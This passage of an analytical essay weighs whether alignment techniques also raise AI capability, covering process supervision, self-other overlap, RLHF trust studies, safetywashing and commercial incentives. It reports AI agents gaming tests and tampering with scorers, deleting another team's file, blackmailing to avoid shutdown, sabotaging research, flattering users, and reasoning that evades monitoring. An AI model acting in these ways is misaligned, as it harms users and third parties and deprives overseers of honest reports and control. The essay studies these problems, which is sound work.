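| AP Chemistry, 60 questions | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics, 45 questions | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12, 84 questions | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of supervision differed. The large reward model replaced the human labelers. Process supervision again did better, however many solutions the researchers used, probably because a model learns more from being told that a ten-step solution went wrong at step six than from being told only that the solution is wrong.

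OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". OpenAI hoped that better performance would lead other developers to adopt the method, but said it didn't know how far the result would hold outside mathematics.

But OpenAI measured only the capability half of the claim. The 2023 version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* calls process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. The argument is reasonable, but the researchers did not test whether the method made any model behave better. They used the reward model only to choose among solutions that a fixed model had already written, not to train that model. A commenter on *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a LessWrong post linking to the announcement, made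 much the same objection, saying that the results were about capability and the connection to safety was an analogy.

The result can equally be classed as a capability improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists it among ways to make models more capable and puts the gain at about 8%, the relative improvement from 72.4% to 78.2%.

### Process supervision after 2023

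In a 2024 post, AE Studio said that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, was the strongest evidence to date that rewarding each reasoning step improves both capability and alignment. It cited o1's fourfold improvement on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it used process supervision to train o1. Without confirmation, o1 is evidence that a reasoning model can be safer than its predecessor, but not that rewarding individual steps made it safer. The better jailbreak score could plausibly come from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training its o1 models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. A model could do this regardless of which kind of reward had taught it to reason.

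Four months after o1 came out, DeepSeek showed that a model could reach similar results in mathematics without process supervision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only a correct final answer in the right format.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training compared each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

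A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every part of a correct answer more likely, including any pointless or mistaken steps. Training on thousands of questions with this crude signal raised R1-Zero's score on AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 model scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

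DeepSeek tried process supervision and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. It struggled to define a single step in general reasoning. It also struggled to judge whether a step was correct, because automatic labels might be unreliable and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. It said that a model trained against a step-scoring reward model would inevitably learn to exploit it. DeepSeek added that its failure did not mean the method could not work.

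R1 also provides some evidence about the safety half of the claim, though that evidence is hard to interpret. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by adding a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. OpenAI had claimed readable reasoning as one benefit of process supervision, and here it came with a small positive alignment tax.

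DeepSeek also tested R1 on 1,120 questions about dangerous or unethical subjects. Without an external filter, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a model with the same base but no long reasoning. With jailbreaks added, the figures were 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. Someone who distrusts outcome rewards would expect this gap, but R1 and V3 differed in other ways too, and DeepSeek did not train a version of R1 with process supervision for comparison.

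*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcome rewards, and that step-based reward models often give noisy scores. *SophiaVL-R1* (2025) warns that models can also exploit step rewards by repeating valid steps or adding meaningless ones. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) found researchers using step rewards in mathematics, programming and robotics, but lists the cost of labels and poor transfer between subjects among the unsolved problems.

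Researchers have made the labels much cheaper, but in a way that weakens the argument for safety. *LeanPRM* (2026) summarises the main approach, which began with a 2023 method called Math-Shepherd. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step is scored by how often the final answer is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step might score 0.75. The label no longer means that a person approved of the step. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, for example, but it would score very well because it gives the right answer, 1/4. *LeanPRM* avoids this problem by taking its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This ties the labels to sound reasoning again, but only in mathematics.

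Process supervision may matter more outside mathematics and programming. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), outcome rewards are enough in those two fields because a computer can check the answer, but they may not be enough for subjective work such as creative writing. Much of the work that worries alignment researchers is also hard to check by its results. The important question is therefore still whether the advantage of process supervision extends beyond mathematics, which OpenAI left open in 2023.

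### The ten papers

AE Studio's February 2025 essay, *Alignment can be the "clean energy" of AI*, lists ten papers under the claim that techniques "often framed as 'safety measures'" can improve performance across the board. Four of them are about making models better at reasoning or planning:

- *Critique Fine-Tuning*, by Wang and colleagues (2025), trains a model to criticise flawed answers instead of imitating good ones.
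- *Step-KTO*, by Lin and colleagues (2025), trains a model on right-or-wrong labels for both the steps and the final answers of mathematical solutions.
- *Zero-Shot Verification-Guided Chain of Thought*, by Chowdhury and Caragea (2025), has a model check its own reasoning without examples to follow.
- *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, by Lee and colleagues (2025), has a model write many candidate plans, then combine and revise the best ones.

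The last of these does not seem to be a safety measure. In one of its tests, the model must hide a coded message in a poem or story, an ability that many safety researchers would rather models did not have.

Two other examples are about the quality of answers. *Shepherd*, by Wang and colleagues at Meta (2023), is a small model that writes critiques of other models' answers. *RAG-Reward*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), trains reward models for systems that look up documents before answering, and one of its criteria is whether the answer contains made-up information.

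The remaining four are closer to alignment. In *Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), Soo and colleagues steer a model by adding numbers to its internal activations, the values that the network computes as it processes text. The paper that AE Studio lists as *Multi-Objective RLHF*, by Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), trains several versions of a model, each with a different balance of goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. *Aligner*, by Ji and colleagues (2024), trains a separate small model to rewrite another model's answers. The tenth paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), studies the capability losses that RLHF causes.

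| Paper | Main aim | Did it measure safety? | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligner* | Helpful, harmless and honest answers | Yes | People and models judged the answers more helpful |
| *Multi-Objective RLHF* | Balancing conflicting goals | Yes, including harmlessness | Better balance between the goals |
| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | Reducing losses from RLHF | Only within one combined reward | Fell during RLHF; averaging recovered some of it |
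| *Feature Guided Activation Additions* | Control over a model's output | Only whether steering worked | Fell as steering got stronger |
| *RAG-Reward* | Better answers from documents | Only made-up content | Better answers |
| *Shepherd* | Better critiques | Not beyond factual accuracy | Critiques about as good as ChatGPT's |
| *Critique Fine-Tuning* | Mathematical reasoning | No | Better than training on correct answers |
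| *Step-KTO* | Mathematical reasoning | No | Better |
| *Zero-Shot Verification-Guided Chain of Thought* | Reasoning | No | Varied with the task and the model |
| *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* | Planning | No | Much better |

*Aligner* is the best example on the list. Ji and colleagues attached their rewriting model to eleven language models, and on average the answers became both more helpful and less harmful. But every answer has to pass through a second model, which takes extra computing. If a model with 7 billion parameters rewrites the answers of one with 70 billion, it adds very roughly a tenth to the computing, which is a performance tax in Leike's sense. A developer could also train the same kind of rewriter for helpfulness alone.

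Two of the papers are evidence against the claim. Soo and colleagues found that stronger steering reduced general ability with every steering method they tested. Mukherjee and colleagues trained several models instead of one because they assumed that people's preferences often conflict. A better compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness is useful, but the need for one suggests a positive alignment tax.

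AE Studio might answer that methods for criticising and checking reasoning could later help people supervise AI systems. That may be true, and it would make these papers useful to alignment researchers, but they still would not be examples of a safer model performing better. AE Studio also admits in the essay that improving capability can give models more ways to get around human oversight, so a paper that measures only capability might describe a change that makes a model less safe.

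### The paper that found a tax

The strangest example on the list is a paper with "alignment tax" in its title, in which Lin and colleagues studied the tax and found that it was substantial.

They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions, then trained it on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. In their main experiments, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model chose the best, and the model learned to imitate it. As training went on, they tested the model on reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation from French.

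As the model's reward score rose, its reading and translation scores fell. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. So the tax grew with the amount of alignment training, at least as measured by the reward. A single before-and-after figure can therefore mislead, because a developer who stops early may report a small loss, or even a gain, when more training would have led to a larger loss.

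Lin and colleagues then compared ways of reducing the tax. They tried stopping early, penalising large changes to the model's parameters, and training it to stay close to its earlier answers. All the methods helped, but they also lowered the reward. The best trade-off came from something very simple, which was to average the parameters of the model before and after RLHF:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

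If α is 0.5 and a parameter was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after, the averaged model uses 0.55. Averaging also beat a version of OpenAI's fix for InstructGPT on two of three tests, even when the researchers mixed in four times as much original training text as RLHF data.

One result does appear to show improvement without a trade-off. When the researchers averaged only the layers nearest the input, both the reward and the test scores improved. They think these layers handle basic features of language that every task needs, so combining two versions makes them more reliable. Based on this idea, they built a method that uses a different α for each part of the network. It raised the reading comprehension score of Zephyr-7B-β, a model that other researchers had already trained on preferences, from 37.5 to 38.9, and its win rate against GPT-4 in a test of helpfulness from 8.1% to 9.3%.

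However, this compares the averaged model with the one that had already been through preference training. A model that drops from 70 to 60 and then recovers to 66 is still 4 points below where it started. Lin and colleagues say in their conclusions that the method does not fully eliminate the alignment tax.

Their models were small, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that the tax might be much lower in a larger, current commercial model. Even so, the paper isn't evidence that the tax is negative. It better supports the older view that alignment reduces capability and research can limit the loss.

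### Self-other overlap

AE Studio's own candidate comes from neuroscience. When people see someone else in pain, their brains respond partly as if the pain were their own. Some studies have found more of this overlap in people who perform extreme acts of altruism, and less in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) suggested that a language model might deceive others less if it represented them more as it represents itself.

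The training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. One tells the model that it has the goal of stealing an item and needs to suggest a room to itself. The other says the same about a burglar called Bob. The researchers run both prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and adjust the model to bring them closer. The quantity they reduce is the mean squared difference. If the activations are (1.0, 0.2) for the model itself and (0.6, 0.4) for Bob, the loss is

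((1.0 − 0.6)² + (0.2 − 0.4)²) / 2 = 0.10

The main appeal of the idea is that this training doesn't directly reward honest answers. A deceptive model could learn to give whatever answers earn a reward, but faking its internal processing might be harder.

To test the method, the researchers told each model that it was in a house with Bob, that it wanted to steal an expensive item and keep it from others, and that only it knew which room the item was in. Bob then asked which room to look in. Sending Bob to the room with the cheap item counted as deception. The researchers also measured general performance with MT-Bench, which uses another AI model to mark responses in a set of conversations out of 10.

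| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob made almost no difference. The new training had a very large effect, and training all three models five times each took only about 65 minutes on a single chip. An earlier abstract, also titled *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gives different figures for Mistral, a drop from 95.2% to 15.9%, but the effect is about as large.

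The result carried over well to new scenarios in the larger models. In a treasure hunt that the training had not covered, deception fell from about 100% to zero in both Gemma and CalmeRys. It hardly changed in Mistral, which still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time. In another new scenario, where the key to an escape room was in one of two rooms, Mistral's rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%.

Capability did not improve. Mistral's MT-Bench score was essentially unchanged, and the two larger models' scores each fell by about 5%. The largest model also became slightly worse at telling its own knowledge from Bob's. Its accuracy when asked where Bob thought an object was fell from 100% before training to 95.2% afterwards. Carauleanu and colleagues fairly describe this as a small impact on capability, but it is still an alignment tax. The tax was larger in the two bigger models than in the small one,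 which is the opposite of what advocates would hope for.

The test is narrow because both the training prompts and the main test were about recommending rooms to burglars. The instructions also told the model to want the expensive item for itself, so a model that deceived Bob was arguably following them. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple and that they had not tried the method on models trained to hide their intentions.

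The researchers ran one experiment with a different kind of AI system, in which two simulated agents moved around a small space with a goal and a trap. One agent knew which was which, and was rewarded for luring the other into the trap. After self-other overlap training, it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it was still rewarded for deception. That is encouraging for honesty, but the agent had presumably become worse at the task it had been set.

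Critics on LessWrong doubt that the idea would still work in a more capable system. One objection is that an AI system has to distinguish itself from others to be useful, so further training for performance would penalise the overlap and gradually remove it. For example, someone who asks an assistant to make them a sandwich does not want it to make one for itself. A defender of the approach replied that humans face the same pressure but have kept their empathy because other pressures favour it. In the simulated agents, the researchers dealt with the problem by adding a second term to the loss that kept the agent's movements close to what they had been. They did not add such a term for the language models, but expect that larger experiments will include one.

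Another objection is that overlap doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a system that suffered when it saw people suffer might painlessly end their lives instead of helping them. A third is that a system able to reflect on its own goals could notice the effects of the training and undo them. Some supporters accept that the method may eventually fail but still prefer it to training that rewards only outward behaviour, which they think a scheming AI system would easily defeat.

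### Which examples are both safer and more capable?

*Aligner* is the strongest example, if one accepts helpfulness ratings as a measure of capability and ignores the compute needed to run a second model. Its answers were both less harmful and more helpful. DeepMind's experiments are nearly as strong, since process supervision led to fewer hidden errors and about the same number of right answers.

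Each of the better-known examples lacks evidence of either a safety gain or a capability gain. OpenAI showed that process supervision picks out correct solutions more often, but only argued that the method was safer. Self-other overlap made models much more honest in a narrow set of situations, and left them about as capable or slightly less so. Most of the ten papers are about capability, with little or no measurement of safety. Lin and colleagues found that models got worse.

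None of this rules out a negative tax. AE Studio wants techniques in which safety and performance can't be separated. Process supervision looked like the best candidate, because the same human judgment that made a step safe to reward also helped the model learn where it had gone wrong. Developers who wanted only the performance have since found ways to do without the human judgment, either by generating the step labels automatically or by rewarding only the final answer.

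## Do the techniques that sell also make AI safer?

Alignment could be commercially worthwhile even if no single technique improves both safety and test scores, because customers may pay more for AI systems that don't cheat, lie or ignore instructions. A company that sells a coding agent will lose business if the agent deletes files or fakes its test results, so it has a reason to fix those faults whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk.

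Users notice some alignment failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. About 43% concern overeager agents, 17% destructive actions, and 9% sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear). The complaints are unverified, but they show what annoys people enough to write about it. Only 15 involve hidden backdoors, perhaps because agents almost never plant them or because users almost never find them.

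Once researchers can measure a fault, they may be able to fix it with little loss of capability. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. It found fixes for all ten that didn't reduce capability, so the alignment tax was about zero, whereas the crude refusal training halved a reasoning model's scores. But Anthropic says that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging, even though researchers can count common failures.

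### Would self-improvement keep the safety part?

AE Studio now makes a more ambitious version of the argument, about systems that keep learning after release. AE Studio argues that if such a system tries many changes to itself and keeps the ones that improve its performance, the system will eventually lose any alignment feature that slows it down. It concludes that alignment has to raise capability to last, so that "improvement selects for it instead of stripping it out".

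The worry behind this is reasonable because further training can weaken good behaviour a model learned earlier, as it did when researchers trained the Qwen model to reason.

The proposed remedy also requires that no version without the safety feature performs better, because selection for capability would favour that version. Suppose an agent scores 100 on useful work, and 104 once it has learned to report its own mistakes, because users can then correct them. Selection favours the honest agent until a variant appears that reports the mistakes users would have found anyway and hides the rest. Users are happier with this variant, and it scores 106. Selection now favours the variant, which has kept the part of honesty that raised its score but lost the part that mattered for safety. Something roughly similar happened to process supervision when developers found that they could get accurate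 reasoning without humans judging each step.

Capability also tends to correct itself in a way that alignment may not. An agent with a false belief about how a program works will find out when the program crashes, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal gets no such signal.

AE Studio's conclusion also assumes that capability is the only thing being selected for. → 

Developers could use a different rule and reject any change that fails a safety test, even if it makes the system more capable. Alignment that makes a system slightly less capable would then last for as long as someone enforced the rule. A developer in a hurry might drop the rule, so this protection is weaker than the kind AE Studio hopes for, but it doesn't depend on a discovery that nobody has made yet. The tests would have to catch the faults that matter.

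### Faults that people can't see

RLHF has the same weakness, because it can only remove faults that people notice. Suppose one answer includes a warning that the code has a bug, while in another the bug is hidden and the code looks finished. If labelers usually prefer the second answer, training will make hidden bugs more common.

Whether RLHF teaches deception depends on how hard it is to do the task well, how hard it is to fool the labeler, and how hard it is for the labeler to check the work. When someone asks for the capital of France, the easiest way to please them is to give the right answer. But if the task is to write a large program that no labeler has time to read, a program that only looks correct may be easier to write than one that works. RLHF could therefore work well on most of what customers ask for today and still fail on the harder work that developers want to automate.

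User approval can also lead a model to behave badly in obvious ways, as OpenAI discovered in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people absurdly. Users posted conversations in which it praised terrible business ideas and congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch the update based on the positive results.

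Bad publicity got the update withdrawn within days, which someone could cite as a reason to trust the market. But this happened because the flattery was blatant enough for people to mock. A slightly flattering model might have passed the same checks, pleased the same users and stayed on sale. Many people were also attached to GPT-4o's usual manner. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, users complained so much that the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

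Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran a more systematic test in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They trained four open models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. They used two methods, PPO and the simpler direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Then they tested the models on five aspects of trustworthiness.

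| Aspect | What the model had to do | Average result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | Better: it missed 38–40%, down from 57% |
| Toxicity | Continue sentences that tend to provoke offensive text | About the same |
| Stereotypes | Say whether it agreed with 1,152 biased statements | Much worse: agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% |
| Truthfulness | Choose the true answer in TruthfulQA | Worse: accuracy fell by about a quarter |
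| Privacy | Keep personal details secret after the user asked it to | Worse: leaks rose by 12% |

Li and colleagues suspect that preference data makes models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain the stereotype result. It might also explain the ethics result. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so the right answer was always "yes, this is immoral." In the stereotype test, "yes" was always the biased answer. A model that had merely learned to say yes more often would do better on the ethics test and worse on the stereotype test without any change in its moral judgment.

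The effects also differed by training stage. Most of the drop in truthfulness and most of the rise in stereotyping came from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, before any reinforcement learning. The privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO. Toxicity rose slightly in the supervised stage and fell again afterwards, probably because some preferred answers were toxic, though fewer than among the rejected ones.

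These were small models, and OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-3 and GPT-4 more truthful. Li and colleagues expected their negative results to carry over to larger models, but for truthfulness that looks doubtful. Their experiment does show that ordinary preference data can make a model more agreeable without making it more trustworthy. A developer who wants the model to keep secrets has to train for that separately.

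### Safety tests that track capability

A company that reports progress on both safety and capability may have measured capability twice. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how often this could happen. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has publicly warned of extinction from AI.

They first needed one number for each model's general capability. They collected results on twelve standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that best captured the differences between models. That sum accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models:

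capability score = B · PC₁

where B is the table of standardised scores and PC₁ is the list of weights. Mixtral 8x22B came out at 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B at −7.56.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and compared the two rankings. When there are no ties, the correlation between the rankings is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A figure near 100% means that the more capable model nearly always gets the better safety score. Near zero, capability says little about safety, and below zero the more capable models tend to do worse.

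Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 82%.

| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Accuracy and calibration combined | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
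| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% |
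| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Several tests described as alignment tests therefore largely measure general capability. MT-Bench is an awkward case for AE Studio, because the team that tested its self-other overlap technique used MT-Bench to measure capability, while Ren and colleagues list it as a standard alignment test. If a new technique raises a model's MT-Bench score, a company can truthfully describe the gain as better alignment or as better capability.

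In the ethics tests, by contrast, more capable models knew more about morality but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. This sycophancy pattern was almost as strong in base models, at −65.6%, so chat training can't fully explain it. The pattern is hard to reconcile with the hope that good behaviour simply comes with capability.

The high correlations are an argument for funding capability research rather than alignment research. If more capable models are also more truthful, then capability research is making AI safer in that respect, and a developer who trains a larger model will get the truthfulness anyway. Anyone seeking money for alignment has to show an improvement beyond what scaling would have produced.

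A correlation across many models is also weak evidence of what a particular technique does to one of them. For example, the Brier score can fairly compare two ways of calibrating the same model, but across different models it mostly reflects accuracy. TruthfulQA could likewise be a fair test of RLHF on a single base model. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, since random scores would have one too. The most convincing evidence for a claim of joint progress would come from a test that has a low correlation and a sensible link to real harm, run on the same model with and without the technique.

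### How often do models on sale cheat?

If customers punish cheating, the models on the market should rarely cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

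| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These results are good news because some of the most capable models cheat least, so a low rate doesn't require a weak model. Newer models also tend to cheat less than older ones from the same company. Claude's rate fell from 14.1% in Opus 5 to 4.1% in Opus 5.5, though the error range on the second figure is 1.2% to 7.8%. We would expect this pattern if companies were working to remove a fault that loses them customers.

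But Google and xAI also sold models that cheated in more than half of the runs. Either their customers didn't know, or they cared more about something else, such as price or speed. Buyers had no independent ranking until December, so the next few releases will be a better test of whether they punish cheating. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, thinks that companies deploying a model want to know it has "reasonable alignment in there by default".

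Companies that do well on one kind of safety don't necessarily do well on others, either. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. But Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% (lower is better) on Gray Swan's test for dark patterns, or manipulative tactics. Customers will dislike manipulation if they notice it, but unnoticed manipulation can be profitable.

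The ranking may also make the leaders look better than they are. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests by having an AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI's figures are probably too low. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models AISI tested cheated. When asked afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time. AISI ran these tests on demanding security work, months before Gray Swan's tests, so newer models or easier tasks in Gray Swan's tests may explain some of the difference.

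Agents can also cheat more in groups than they do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A business that picks a model because it rarely cheats alone could still end up with a team of agents that often cheats.

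There is one good argument that fixing ordinary cheating helps with larger dangers. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that holds generally, a company that pleases customers by stopping its agents from gaming tests also reduces a risk those customers never considered. The safety benefit depends on the training method, because customers would be just as satisfied with training that removed the cheating people can see and left the habit intact elsewhere.

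### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Anthropic has tested this directly. In experiments published in 2025, models from several companies behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated how to prevent such behavior. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so it had not taught the model how to behave when acting on its own with tools.

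The researchers first trained the model on situations like those in the test. About 10,000 examples of Claude Sonnet 4 resisting the temptation to misbehave cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples cut it to about 1%.

A very different set of training examples worked as well as the larger set, with 3 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 85 million. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. The model was not in danger itself and had nothing to gain. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

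The two kinds of training looked equally good on the original test, but training on advice did better on a broader automated audit. Two models that Anthropic sold differed in a similar way. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training, had a rate of zero. Yet Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This matters commercially because a customer comparing only blackmail rates would have had little reason to prefer Opus 4.5.

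The better training did not need more data, so expense can't be the obstacle to a company using it. The company needs a reason to keep looking for problems once the score is good. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can make matters worse by hiding the symptom that would have revealed the problem.

The researchers also found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that improvements of this kind survived later reinforcement learning. This matters for AE Studio's selection argument because it shows that alignment can last through further training even if it doesn't make the model more capable. However, the later training was itself meant to make the model less harmful, so a stronger test would be a long period of training for capability alone. The researchers do not claim that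 their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In a small example from the earlier experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

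Lindsey also describes a case in which greater capability makes safety work harder. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Few customers would object to a model that reaches the right answer with less text, so selection for performance would keep this change. But the change removes one of the main ways to catch a model that is hiding something.

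Good behaviour in current products is therefore weak evidence about later systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### Which faults do companies have a reason to fix?

A fault costs a company money when customers notice it, suffer from it and can go elsewhere. Faking test results meets all three conditions. Helping a customer commit fraud may meet none of them, because the customer is pleased and someone else is harmed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists assisting fraud among its 2026 case studies of misbehaviour by models from several developers, along with sabotaging code and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI. Customers' preferences alone won't make a company pay for harm to outsiders, though lawsuits and regulation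 can.

Customers may also want the persistence that can lead agents to cause harm. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems behind the incidents: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. People pay for agents that don't give up at obstacles. Teaching an agent which obstacles to respect is harder than making it more or less persistent, and customers may never learn what the agent did to complete their task.

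A company's financial incentive to prevent the worst outcomes is too small, even if it understands the risk perfectly. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and each year its AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $50 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million a year. That gives it a financial reason to spend only up to 1% of the expected harm on removing the risk. The numbers are invented, but there will be a gap for any disaster that costs much more than the company is worth.

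Markets also correct problems through repetition, as buyers try a product, complain, and switch to a better one, and sellers adjust. This worked on GPT-4o's flattery within three days, and it may well be working on cheating. It can't work on a failure that nobody survives to complain about, or on one that appears only when a system is powerful enough to get away with it.

Better tests would let buyers detect some faults that are now hidden. A bank that can see how often an agent cheats can refuse to buy it, and an army may insist on evidence that a model behaves the same way when it is not being observed. Developers would then have a commercial reason to do well on those tests, but also to train on anything that resembles them, which is how Sonnet 4.5 came to have an excellent blackmail score and worse behaviour elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to prevent such training.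 It also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

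## Does the promise of capability pull safety researchers toward product work?

OpenAI repeatedly denied computing power to a team working on the safety of future AI systems, and one of the team's leaders said that safety had come second to products. Skeptics of the commercial argument fear this kind of outcome. It is harder to show that the argument caused it, or that long-term safety research has shrunk across the field.

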